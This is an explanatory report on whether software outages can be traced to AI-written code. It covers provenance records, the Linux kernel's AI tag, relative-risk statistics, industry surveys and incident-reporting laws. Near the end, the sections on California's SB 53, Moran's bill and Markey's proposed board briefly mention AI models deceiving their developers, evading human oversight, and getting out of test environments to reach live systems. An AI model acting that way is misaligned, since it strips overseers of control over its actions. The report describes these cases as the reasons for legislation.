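Anyone with write access can alter an ordinary trace, so agentdiff signs its records with a secret key on the programmer's computer. Colleagues check the signature with the matching public key, which agentdiff keeps in the repository. The check fails if someone has altered the record since it was signed.

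A valid signature shows that the record came from someone with Nadia's key and has not changed since, but not that it was true when she signed it. She controls the key and the computer, so she could sign an invented record. agentdiff also lets an agent submit its own statement of intent and a "trust" score, and signing these doesn't make them more accurate. The project therefore claims too much when it sums up its advantage over detectors as "Provenance proves, detection guesses."

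*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) addresses the harder problem of creating a record that shows the conversation someone presents is the one that took place. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the body that sets internet standards. Besides a signature, it proposes using existing methods to collect evidence about how the recording was made and to make the records open to audit.

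The draft was at an early stage and was due to expire in August 2026. Its format for conversations had been checked against 1,452 sessions from five coding tools, but the part that connects a conversation to lines of code had not yet been tested on real data. The sessions from Cursor had no timestamps or model name, so the software that converted them filled in "unknown", and signing a record can't restore information that the original tool never saved.

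Supply-chain attestations are older and concern a later stage. in-toto is a framework for signed statements about the steps that produced a piece of software, and SLSA is a set of security standards that uses such statements to show which source code and build system a program came from. Such a statement could confirm to Callum that the crashed program contained commit 7c41e9, but it wouldn't show whether Nadia wrote the division by hand or an AI generated it.

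| Design | What it records | Who or what writes it | Where it is | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | AI's help with a commit, sometimes the tool | Programmer or tool | Commit message | Add or delete a line |
| Git AI | Lines, agent, model, link to transcript | Hooks in the agent | Git note, with the transcript elsewhere | Edit the note |
| Agent Trace | Lines and, optionally, contributor, model, conversation | Any tool that follows the format | Tool maker's choice | Edit the record, unless the tool signs it |
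| agentdiff | Lines, agent, model, start of the request | Hooks, with the programmer's key | Separate area of the repository | Sign a false record |
| Verifiable Agent Conversations | The conversation, with lines planned | Recording software | Open | Deceive the recorder before it signs |
| SLSA and in-toto | Source version and build steps | Usually the build system | Usually with the finished program | Take over the build system or its key |

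### When the defect surfaces months later

Callum's search came eight months after Nadia's commit. Suppose that by then she had left, the company had wiped her laptop and the team had moved to another AI tool.

A trailer would still be in the commit message, but it would not show whether the model wrote line 58. A Git AI note would show this if the team had shared its notes and copied them whenever it moved the repository. If Nadia had used the version for individuals, the transcript would be only on her laptop, so Callum would know that a model wrote the division but not that she had told it every depot makes deliveries. In Classmethod's setup, even the trace would be missing, because its author keeps the trace file out of version control to avoid cluttering the history.

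The shortest records therefore tend to last longest, and the conversation, which explains the most, is the easiest to lose. A link to an AI company's server works only as long as the company keeps the conversation and the customer keeps her account. Some defects go undetected for much longer than eight months. Linux Stans reports that when Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, used AI tools to investigate one kernel bug in October 2026, a test program found three more, all dating from 2013. A link would have to work for 13 years to help trace a defect that old.

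A company that runs critical software could copy each conversation into its own archive when it merges the change and keep the copy for as long as the code is in use. That would cost more than keeping the link, and the company would have to protect a large store of sensitive text.

### What a perfect record would prove

A true and complete provenance record that nobody could lose would prove that AI wrote the lines, which is the third link in the chain of proof. It would help much less with the other three links.

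Nadia's request shows what the function was supposed to do. That helps prove the fault if nobody wrote a specification, but Callum still has to test the code. Whether the fault caused the outage depends on what happened in November, and a record from March contains nothing about that.

The fourth link is whether a person working without AI would probably have avoided the mistake. Nadia believed that every depot made deliveries, so she might have left out the check too, or writing the line herself might have made her think of a new depot. With a perfect record, an investigator could send the same request and files to the same model 100 times, if its maker still offered it, and count how often the check was missing. But the record wouldn't show how often engineers would have left it out.

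Complete records would also let staff at Amazon and Microsoft check their companies' denials quickly. Signing the records would help outsiders only if the companies published them and outsiders trusted whoever held the signing key.

### The argument over adoption

Supporters want these records for several reasons, and tracing outages is seldom the main one. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a statement by the company behind the coding agent Devin, promotes the format to managers who want to see how people and agents divide the work. It also argues that agents will perform better if they can read the conversations behind existing code. Cognition offers no measurements of this for Agent Trace and says the data in its sample dashboards is made up. If the prediction is right, companies would have an everyday reason to keep the records, and investigators could use them too.

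The kernel developers argued over whether the information was worth collecting. In the July debate, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the project's senior maintainers, defended the tag, saying, "We want to know if a LLM is being used." By October he supported removing it, according to Linuxiac. A maintainer discussing Brauner's patch asked why information that mostly helps reviewers should end up in the permanent history. That is a fair question from a reviewer, who is finished with a patch after accepting it, but an investigator may need the information years later, when it is too late to ask for it.

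Another participant in the same discussion said the rule was impossible to enforce, since people can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise. According to Linux Stans, Laurent Pinchart answered this kind of objection in October by arguing that a rule tells contributors what the project expects, and that this has value even if some of them cheat. He is probably right that a rule helps guide honest contributors, but a tag can still be nearly useless as evidence if most contributors leave it out.

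Torvalds argued that whoever submits the code answers for it. "I expect people to understand what they are doing," he wrote, and he compared rules about AI to a ban on compilers. This rule for accepting patches works without any record of the tools used, but it establishes only who is responsible for a failure, not what caused it. Torvalds himself disclosed more than the tag had required. When he described a set of experimental changes that same week, he wrote that an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, had done the code, tests, review and first draft of the text under his direction.

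Stigma also helped to end the tag. Torvalds thought that many people were ashamed to admit using AI, and some contributors had kept quiet for fear of a backlash. The experiments in which colleagues rated AI users as less competent suggest that this fear is reasonable. Software that records every edit automatically would not rely on programmers to disclose their AI use, but they could still evade it by pasting text from a browser. agentdiff has a setting that rejects changes in which AI wrote more than a chosen share of the lines, which would give programmers another reason to hide their AI use this way.

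Conversations with a model can contain passwords, customer data or business plans. Unless the programmer turns the feature off, agentdiff saves roughly the first 100 characters of each request where anyone who can read the repository can see them. Cognition prefers a link to the conversation, partly to keep personal information out of the trace. Git AI's team version filters out secrets and personal data, but it also offers managers a view of who uses agents effectively. Engineers who expect their managers to judge them by the record have a reason to manipulate it. Employers also care about secrecy. Theodore Ts'o, quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026) on the kernel's mailing list, pointed out that a developer may be using an unreleased model whose name is not public.

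Deciding what counts as assistance is also getting harder. According to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), kernel developers now have a budget for running models that review patches and edit commit messages. If a model's review counted as AI assistance, nearly every patch might eventually need the tag, which would then no longer distinguish anything. Records of individual lines avoid this problem because they separate writing from reviewing.

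Agent Trace has many backers but no published count of users. Cognition listed Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules, Amp, OpenCode and Git AI among its supporters in January 2026. Thoughtworks (2026), a consultancy that rates new technology, saw "early signals of adoption" in April and put the format in its "Assess" category. Classmethod reported in June that no standard tool existed for reading the traces, and that neither Git nor Jujutsu had built-in support. It also noted that Cursor sells business customers a separate feature that measures how much of their committed code AI wrote. The kernel's 10% is better evidence of how people behave when a project asks them to disclose AI use, though few maintainers tried to enforce that rule.

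### Does EU law require marking?

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems generating "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The article doesn't mention source code, and its wording alone doesn't settle whether the duty covers it. Code is text, so a literal reading could include it. But the Act's preamble justifies the duty by the risks of misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception, none of which arise from a function that averages delivery times. The article also exempts systems to the extent that they perform "an assistive function for standard editing". That might cover a tool that completes a line as the programmer types, but it is a poor fit for an agent that writes a whole program.

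Even the broad reading would give investigators little. The duty falls on the company that provides the AI system, and the article doesn't require programmers to preserve the mark when they commit the code. The mark also doesn't have to identify the conversation or the lines that a person later changed. The company might choose a watermark, which is weak on a single line and may not survive refactoring. Article 50's separate rule on disclosing AI-generated text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it doesn't apply to a parcel company's scheduling program.

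## If single failures cannot be traced, can statistics show AI's share?

Even a perfect provenance record can't show whether a person would have avoided a model's mistake. Epidemiologists have long faced a similar problem. A doctor usually can't prove that smoking caused one patient's lung cancer, because people who have never smoked get it too. But smokers get it many times as often as otherwise similar people, so smoking must have caused most of the smokers' cases, even if nobody can say which ones. An investigator could estimate AI's share of software failures in the same way, by comparing how often AI-written and human-written changes fail.

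### Relative risk and excess failures

Relative risk (RR) is the rate of harm in an exposed group divided by the rate in an unexposed group. Here the exposed group is the changes that AI wrote. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes in a year and AI writes half of them. That share is realistic. *AI in engineering* (2026), from DX, a company that measures software teams' productivity, puts AI-authored code at more than half of merged code. If 15 of the 500 AI-written changes cause a failure (3%) and 10 of the 500 human-written ones do (2%), the relative risk is 3% divided by 2%, or 1.5.

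AI-written changes account for 15 of the 25 failures, or 60%. But if people had written those 500 changes, about ten would have failed at the usual rate for human-written code. That leaves about five excess failures, or 20% of the total.

The probability of causation is the chance that a given failure in AI-written code is one of the excess failures. The general formula is (RR − 1)/RR, which here gives 5 out of 15, or one in three. The population attributable fraction is the excess as a share of all failures. If *p* is the share of changes that AI wrote and the human failure rate is set to 1, AI adds *p*(RR − 1) to the average rate for all changes, making it 1 + *p*(RR − 1). The fraction is therefore *p*(RR − 1)/(1 + *p*(RR − 1)). With *p* = 0.5 and RR = 1.5, that is 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

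The table keeps *p* at 0.5 and varies the relative risk.

| Relative risk | Failures in AI-written changes | Excess share of all failures | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 67% |

The probability of causation passes one half only when the relative risk is above 2. Below that, statistics alone can't show that a particular failure probably would not have happened without AI, but details of the case still can. At sketch.dev, for example, the way the model moved the code makes AI a much more likely cause than it is for the average failure in AI-written code.

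### When the comparison misleads

The main assumption in these calculations is that the two groups of changes are alike except for who or what wrote them. Suppose easy changes fail 1% of the time and hard ones 4%, regardless of the author. If 80% of AI's changes are hard but only 20% of people's are, AI's changes will fail 3.4% of the time and people's 1.6%. The relative risk is then about 2.1, and the formula attributes just over half of the failures in AI's changes to AI, although it caused none of them. Comparing hard changes with hard ones and easy with easy gives the correct relative risk of 1. Conversely, if the team saves its easy work for AI, a tool can look safe even if it makes more mistakes than people do.

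The formula for the probability of causation also assumes that the model never prevents a failure. Suppose that in those 500 changes the model avoids six of the ten failures people would have caused, but causes 11 that they would not have. The total is still 15 and the relative risk is still 1.5, but 11 of the 15 failures, or 73%, would not have happened if people had written the code. One in three is therefore a minimum. Even a model with the same failure rate as people could cause many failures that a person would have avoided.

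Small samples are another problem. If AI wrote half of all changes and its changes were no riskier than the rest, they would still account for 15 or more of 25 failures about one time in five by chance. Researchers would need roughly 3,800 changes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% and a 3% failure rate.

### More changes, more failures

Relative risk doesn't account for the number of changes. A company that makes 1,000 changes a year with a 2% failure rate has 20 failures. If AI lets it make 2,000 changes at the same failure rate, it has 40. The relative risk is 1 and both formulas give zero, but customers experience twice as many failures.

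The formulas compare each AI-written change with the same change written by a person. The doubling appears only when we compare the company with how it would have operated without AI, when it would have made half as many changes. An engineer deciding how to do a task needs the first comparison, while customers who want to know why the service fails more often need the second. The extra changes may also have brought those customers new features and repairs.

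Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, has published figures close to this pattern. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, while the share of new lines attributed to AI rose from almost none to at least 82.6% by June 2026. Incidents grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes. If they grew exactly in proportion, about 60% of the later incidents came from the extra volume, even though the average change was no riskier. But Honeycomb was also working to keep its systems stable, and without that work the newer changes might have failed more often. Spotify's monthly merged changes also more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company responded by reviewing its quality and reliability controls.

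A higher volume of changes can also make each one riskier. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, cites a tracker of 63 major cloud outages since 2020, most of which began with a change, and argues that developers read code no faster than they did ten years ago. If he is right, each change gets less careful review as volume grows, including human-written changes, which wait in the same queue. Suppose AI-written and human-written changes both fail 2% of the time when reviewers have enough time and 3% when they don't. A comparison made after reviewers become overloaded gives a relative risk of 1, although AI's volume has raised both failure rates by half.

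### DORA's surveys

DORA is a Google research programme that surveys people who build software. One of its main measures of stability is the change failure rate, the share of deployments that fail. RedMonk (2025) explains that in 2024 DORA added the rework rate, the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a problem in production.

*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) draws on survey answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. In its review of the year, DORA (2025) concluded that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. In the previous year's survey of about 3,000 people, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in stability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the 2025 report expresses effects in standard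 deviations from the mean. Readers therefore can't compare the two years' figures directly or convert the newer ones into a number of extra incidents.

To identify AI's role, DORA asked people how much they used it and how their software delivery was going, rather than tracing failed deployments to changes written by a model. @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026) reports that 90% of respondents used AI at work by 2025. The comparison was therefore mostly between heavier and lighter users, who may differ in many other ways. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute* notes that the researchers did not show that AI-generated programs directly cause more failures. It adds that the larger number of changes contributes to the problem.

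The change failure rate also depends on how much a team puts into each deployment. *20 months on a platform for real-time quality analysis of video streams* (2026), an engineer's account of one team that adopted Claude Code, reports that the change failure rate rose from about 8% to about 17%. The number of pull requests per release also grew. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before somebody merges it. If each pull request has a 2% chance of breaking a release, a release with four of them fails about 8% of the time and a release with nine fails about 17% of the time. Bigger releases could therefore explain the whole increase, although the team also grew from one engineer to 11 at its peak.

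DORA's 2026 report on the return on investment in AI uses a model in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). If the number of deployments stayed the same, one in six failures after adoption would be additional. But these rates come from a financial model, not from a count of failures. @IT reports that Google offers a calculator that lets companies replace the model's assumptions with their own.

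### Faros's telemetry

Faros sells software for tracking how companies use AI coding tools. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) analyses telemetry, the data that work systems record automatically, from about two years of work by 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams on the Faros platform. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters of lowest AI use with the two of highest. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* defines an incident as an outage, security event or system failure that reaches real users. Monthly incidents were 57.9% higher in the quarters of highest use, and incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher.

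The two increases can both be true of the same teams only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half, yet Faros reports that merges per developer rose by 16.2%. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request should have risen by only about 36%.

Faros may have calculated the figures from different sets of teams. It may also have averaged the teams' percentage changes, which gives a lot of weight to teams that started with few incidents. For example, one team might go from one incident per 100 pull requests to five, an increase of 400%, while another goes from ten to nine, a decrease of 10%. The average change would be an increase of 195%, but the two teams together would go from 11 incidents to 14, an increase of 27%.

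Faros says in its report that the probability of an incident per merged pull request has more than tripled. On its questions page, Faros withdraws that reading and calls the figure a ratio, because one pull request can be linked to several incidents and an incident may have nothing to do with the latest merge.

Faros inferred AI's role from how widely a team used AI tools, not from who or what wrote the faulty changes, so the 242.7% can't serve as a relative risk in the formulas. AI use was growing throughout the industry, so a team's quarters of highest use usually came after its quarters of lowest use. Anything else that changed in between, such as customer growth, staff cuts or stricter incident reporting, would also affect the result. DX reports that many organisations' failure rates now swing by three percentage points around a benchmark of 4%, and that AI has amplified this volatility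 but didn't create it. Comparing each team with similar teams whose AI use stayed flat would remove some of these effects.

The size of the changes matters as well. Faros found that the average pull request grew by 51.3% while bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%. If those averages describe the same work, bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. Faros plans to examine whether the rise in bugs and incidents remains after adjusting for size.

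Faros considers telemetry better evidence than DORA's surveys because developers may feel productive long before they notice the damage. That is a good reason to prefer telemetry for counting incidents, which people can forget or misjudge. But data on tool use is no better than a survey at identifying who or what wrote a faulty line. The two sources are also not always independent. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* cites DORA for a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents, which match Faros's figures too closely to count as separate findings.

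### What engineering leaders report

In Undo's survey, 81% of engineering leaders reported an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools. Stokel-Walker's headline uses the word "causes", but the survey measured only reported links. The sample is not neutral because all the respondents worked on critical software, and neither is the sponsor, because Undo sells debugging tools.

The 81% also doesn't measure AI's share of incidents, because an organisation needs only one such incident in six months to be counted. If an organisation has 55 incidents and AI plays a part in 3% of them, the chance that at least one involves AI is about 81%. If it has only ten incidents, AI would have to play a part in about 15% of them for the same chance. About 79% of the leaders surveyed said their release cycles were no faster than before AI, so more frequent releases probably don't explain the incidents, though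 each release may contain more code.

Other companies that sell tools for checking, securing or monitoring software have asked similar questions. In March 2026, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 500 American engineers and engineering leaders for Qodo. Aikido's *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026) covers 450 security leaders, developers and security engineers in Europe and the United States. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) is based on the views of technology leaders.

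| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qodo | At least one AI-related production incident | 89% |
| Undo | An incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in six months | 81% |
| New Relic | More incidents when AI-generated code ships | 78% |
| Qodo | A full outage caused by AI-generated code | 25% |
| Aikido | A serious incident from security flaws in AI-generated code | 20% |

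Much of the spread comes from the wording. Qodo's broad category includes security vulnerabilities, which 53% of organisations had experienced, and bugs, which 44% had experienced, according to *Developers Trust AI Code. They Also Don't Trust It. Both Are True*. A vulnerability that nobody exploits may never interrupt a service. In Aikido's survey, another 49% reported a minor issue, and including them would raise its figure from 20% to 69%.

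New Relic's respondents mostly rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code at review, but 78% reported more incidents after release. Reviewers may be missing faults in code that looks good, or their companies may be releasing more code. A relative risk, which is the failure rate of AI-written changes divided by that of human-written changes, would help to separate these explanations, but these surveys provide neither rate.

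### Data for a sound estimate

The cleanest comparison would be an experiment that randomly assigns each task to AI or a person. Such experiments are becoming difficult to run, as the research organisation METR found while studying how AI affects developers' productivity. According to O'Reilly, many people opted out, and the most enthusiastic developers will no longer work without AI.

Researchers could instead run a case-control study, a method epidemiologists use for rare diseases. They would compare 1,000 changes that caused incidents with 1,000 similar changes that didn't, all from the same repositories and months. Suppose AI wrote 60% of the first group and 50% of the second. The odds that AI wrote a change would be 60 to 40 in the first group and 50 to 50 in the second, a ratio of 1.5. If incidents are rare, this means AI-written changes are about 1.5 times as likely to cause one as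 other changes. The researchers would have to establish the authorship of only 2,000 changes, but they would need records made at the time of the edit, because a detector's errors could easily hide a difference of ten percentage points.

Researchers would also have to match the changes by task and by how busy the reviewers were. Matching by size is riskier. If a model writes 500 lines where a person would have written 100, its changes may fail because of the extra length, and comparing only changes of equal length would hide that. Researchers could calculate the relative risk with and without matching by size to see how much of the difference comes from length.

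All the companies in the study would need the same definition of an incident, such as any unplanned disruption to customers that engineers have traced to a specific change. Researchers should also follow every change for the same length of time after deployment, because AI-written code is newer on average and has had less time to fail. A three-month follow-up would have missed the defect behind Microsoft's November outage. The companies would also have to report how many changes and incidents they had each month before and after they adopted AI, so that researchers could measure the effect of volume.

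## Would such a failure be recorded as an AI incident?

Researchers could estimate AI's share of software failures more easily if companies had to report failures to a common register. Several laws and public databases already collect reports of AI incidents, but most of them cover harm that follows from the use or malfunction of an AI system, such as a chatbot or a self-driving car. That definition is hard to apply to AI-written code, because the program that fails may contain no AI.

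In a hypothetical example, Aoife works for a Dublin payments company that collects electricity bills from 600,000 households. In March she has a coding agent write code that starts the nightly billing run at 01:30. When the clocks go back on 25 October, 01:30 comes twice, and the program starts a second run while the first is still going. The two runs lock each other out of the database, and nobody can pay a bill for nine hours. Engineers then stop both runs and restore every record from a backup. A saved session proves that the agent wrote the faulty line, so the only open question is whether anyone has to report the outage as an AI incident.

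### The EU AI Act's definition

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as it stood after the changes of July 2026. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
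- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the Act, the coding agent is an AI system, but the billing program is not, because it follows a fixed schedule and doesn't infer anything from its input. The faulty line the agent wrote could count as a malfunction that "indirectly" led to an outage seven months later.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) supports this reading. One of its examples of indirect harm is an AI system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. The AI system still counts as an indirect cause even though the doctor chose the treatment, so the same should hold when Aoife approved the code. The draft excludes harm that comes from "unexpected errors by the system-users", and the agent's maker could argue that this applies because Aoife should have caught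 the fault. But an engineer missing a mistake in code she didn't write is hardly unexpected.

The draft's test of causation is also easier to meet than the chain of proof for an outage. A malfunction is a cause if the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without it. This test compares the agent's faulty line with a correct one, so it wouldn't matter that Aoife might well have forgotten about the clocks herself. The provider, the company that makes the AI system, needs to establish only a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which reproduces the Act's main reporting rule.

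Article 73 would still not cover Aoife's outage, because it applies only to high-risk AI systems. The Act identifies these mainly by their purpose, such as screening job applicants or keeping infrastructure safe, and a general coding agent has no such purpose. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July changes, says a system intended only for user assistance or automation is not a safety component. An agent that helped write the control software for a dam would therefore probably fall outside Article 73 too.

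Article 73 also has little practical effect yet. It formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amended *Article 113* delays the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the delay lasts until 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Until the definition applies, it is unclear which systems the reporting duty could cover.

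Another obstacle is that the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. A payments network may be critical infrastructure, and the draft guidance counts disruption of "social and economic activities" as serious. Its examples of irreversible disruption include ruined equipment that takes years to replace and financial records that nobody can restore. Aoife's company recovered everything, but the outage might have qualified if the two billing runs had destroyed a night's payments along with the backup.

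This condition rules out most outages, even large ones. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 would probably not qualify even if a model had written the faulty July fix, because the service came back. Outages are also hard to classify as serious harm to property, because the draft uses that term for property that people can no longer use for its purpose, and lost sales don't obviously fit. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports broad criticism from industry that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

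### The duty on makers of the most capable models

The Act has a second reporting duty, which fits AI-written code better. Since August 2025, it has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models. As Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* quotes it, they must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The duty doesn't depend on a high-risk use, so it could cover the model behind Aoife's agent.

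Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what they should then report, including the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, and a root cause analysis describing the outputs that "directly or indirectly" led to the incident and the inputs behind them. In the Dublin case, the output is the billing code and the input is Aoife's request. A provider that followed the code of practice would have to write down much of what a good provenance record contains, and keep it for at least five years.

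The harm still has to be serious in the Act's sense, so a reversible outage would probably not qualify. The provider also has to find out about it. The maker of Aoife's model may have a record of her session in March but can't see the crash in October. Her employer sees the crash but may not know that a model wrote the line, and doesn't have this reporting duty anyway. Unless one of them contacts the other, neither will know about both the session and the crash.

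### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model, "loss of control" of a model that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

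Aoife's agent did what she asked, under her supervision, and nobody got hurt. The failure wouldn't qualify even if the same line of code had caused $2 billion in damage, because an ordinary bug involves none of the conduct on that list. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. After amendments, it closely resembles California's law, so it would probably leave out the billing failure as well.

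A bill in Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, has a similar focus. According to PYMNTS, it would require AI companies to report certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight, to the Commerce Department within seven days.

Lawmakers have good reason to focus on dangerous behaviour by models. A state office that received a report of every bug in AI-written code could easily overlook a report of a model that had escaped its controls. But because of this focus, incident counts under these laws can't be used to estimate how often AI-written code fails.

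### Rules that cover any outage

Aoife's company would have to report its outage anyway, under a law that isn't about AI. DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms (not the Google research programme of the same name), covers unplanned events that harm a firm's systems or services, including attacks, floods and bugs. Firms must report major incidents, and a nine-hour failure that stops 600,000 households from paying would almost certainly count as one.

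The NIS2 directive has similar rules for energy, transport, health care and other important sectors. The Commission's draft guidance quotes the directive's definition of an incident, "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. If an electricity supplier ran Aoife's code itself, it would report a severe disruption under NIS2. Neither law requires the damage to be irreversible.

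The table compares what a final report has to say about the cause.

| Rules | Who reports | Final report due | What it says about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act code of practice for the most capable models | Maker of the model | 60 days after the incident ends | Chain of events, and the model's inputs and outputs |
| DORA | Financial firm | One month after the previous report | A category of root cause, with details |
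| NIS2 | Company or public body that runs the service | One month after the main notification | The threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident |

DORA's standard form offers five broad categories of root cause: malicious action, process failure, system failure, human error and external event. Aoife's employer could justify choosing system failure because the program malfunctioned, process failure because testing missed the clock change, or human error because Aoife approved the faulty code. None of these categories shows that a model wrote the code. Even if the company mentioned the agent in its description of the cause, a regulator who counted reports by category would miss it.

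These forms would be better if they also asked whether an AI tool wrote or changed the code that failed, and what the evidence is, with "unknown" as a possible answer. Regulators would then at least learn how many companies can answer. They already receive the reports, so the change would take little extra work. There may be an opportunity to add the question to NIS2 reporting, since White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes other proposed amendments to the directive that lawmakers were still negotiating after July 2026.

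### How public databases choose their entries

Reports to regulators are mostly confidential, so researchers and journalists often turn to public databases. One of the best known is the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts as harm, and it has to be irreversible only for the OECD's separate category of serious incidents. Aoife's outage would probably count, because she used an AI system and the result stopped a payment service.

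The OECD's monitor draws on news articles, and its entries carry summaries marked as AI-generated. One entry, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon*, attributes the outages of March 2026 to inadequate review of AI-generated code and extends the claim to Amazon's cloud business. A copy from 18 November 2026 still said this and did not mention Amazon's denial that AI-written code was involved. The page warns readers not to report its contents as the OECD's official views, but a researcher who downloads hundreds of entries to count them may never see the warning.

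The entry may be correctly labeled an AI incident even if its description is wrong. Amazon admitted that in one incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool, which could count under the OECD's broad definition. A corrected entry would describe one outage involving bad advice, not several caused by AI-written code. The total number of AI incidents would stay the same, but a researcher counting failures of AI-written code would have to exclude the entry.

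Another entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup*, offers only an article's statement as evidence that AI-generated code caused the failure, though the story may well be true. The entry also treats the start-up's production system as critical infrastructure. EU law reserves that term for things "necessary for the provision of an essential service", and few start-ups' servers meet that definition.

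The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people to submit reports and editors to review them. It accepts alleged harms in which an AI system is implicated. This is sensible for an archive, because requiring proof would exclude most of what the press reports, but it means that an entry records a claim without establishing that it is true. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, considers both systems too limited in scope and reliability for government use and better suited to public accountability.

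Databases that depend on the news can also miss far more cases than they wrongly include. Suppose AI-written code contributes to 200 serious outages in a year. Journalists learn of AI's part in ten of them and wrongly blame AI for five others. The database then has 15 entries, a third of them wrong, and has missed 95% of the real cases. Removing the five wrong entries would make the list more accurate but its total even further below 200. If reporters take twice as much interest the next year, the number of entries may double even if AI-written code is no more dangerous.

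### What air accident investigators can demand

In US aviation, an independent agency does this work, rather than journalists or the companies involved. Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). The board determines the probable causes and recommends ways to prevent a repeat. By law, its investigators can inspect wreckage and records and subpoena people who refuse to cooperate.

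An investigator with the same powers could demand the commits, logs and saved sessions needed to test Amazon's and Microsoft's denials. She could also ask the AI company for a conversation that the engineer's employer never had a copy of, if the AI company had kept it.

A subpoena can't recover a programmer's session with a model if everyone has deleted it, and programmers have no duty to save these sessions comparable to the rules for airliners. Airliners must carry recorders that save flight data and cockpit sound, because regulators decided long ago that investigators couldn't rely on memory and wreckage.

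Air accident investigation also addresses the fear that keeps engineers quiet, because American law bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause in lawsuits for damages. This protects the company more than the individual, but like a blameless postmortem, it separates learning what happened from deciding who should pay.

### Proposals for an investigation board

The EU has already given its AI Office some of an investigator's powers. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Office can inspect a company's premises, question staff, and order the company to explain its AI systems and preserve data. These powers are meant for enforcing the Act rather than explaining accidents. They cover AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI on very large online platforms. The Office could use them on the maker of Aoife's agent if that company had also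 made the model, but not on Aoife's employer, which only uses the agent.

In the United States, Senator Edward Markey has proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations in response to a series of incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments and reached live systems on the internet. AI companies largely investigate such breaches themselves, and SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that critics see a conflict of interest. The president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them.

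Like the NTSB, the board would have no power to regulate. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* says the board could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. The board would mainly investigate major cybersecurity incidents, but the outage in Aoife's billing program was accidental. Whether the board could investigate it would depend on how the law defined such incidents.

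A bipartisan bill for a review board followed in November, when accidental failures were in the news. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on it in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, during a run of outages that included Microsoft's.

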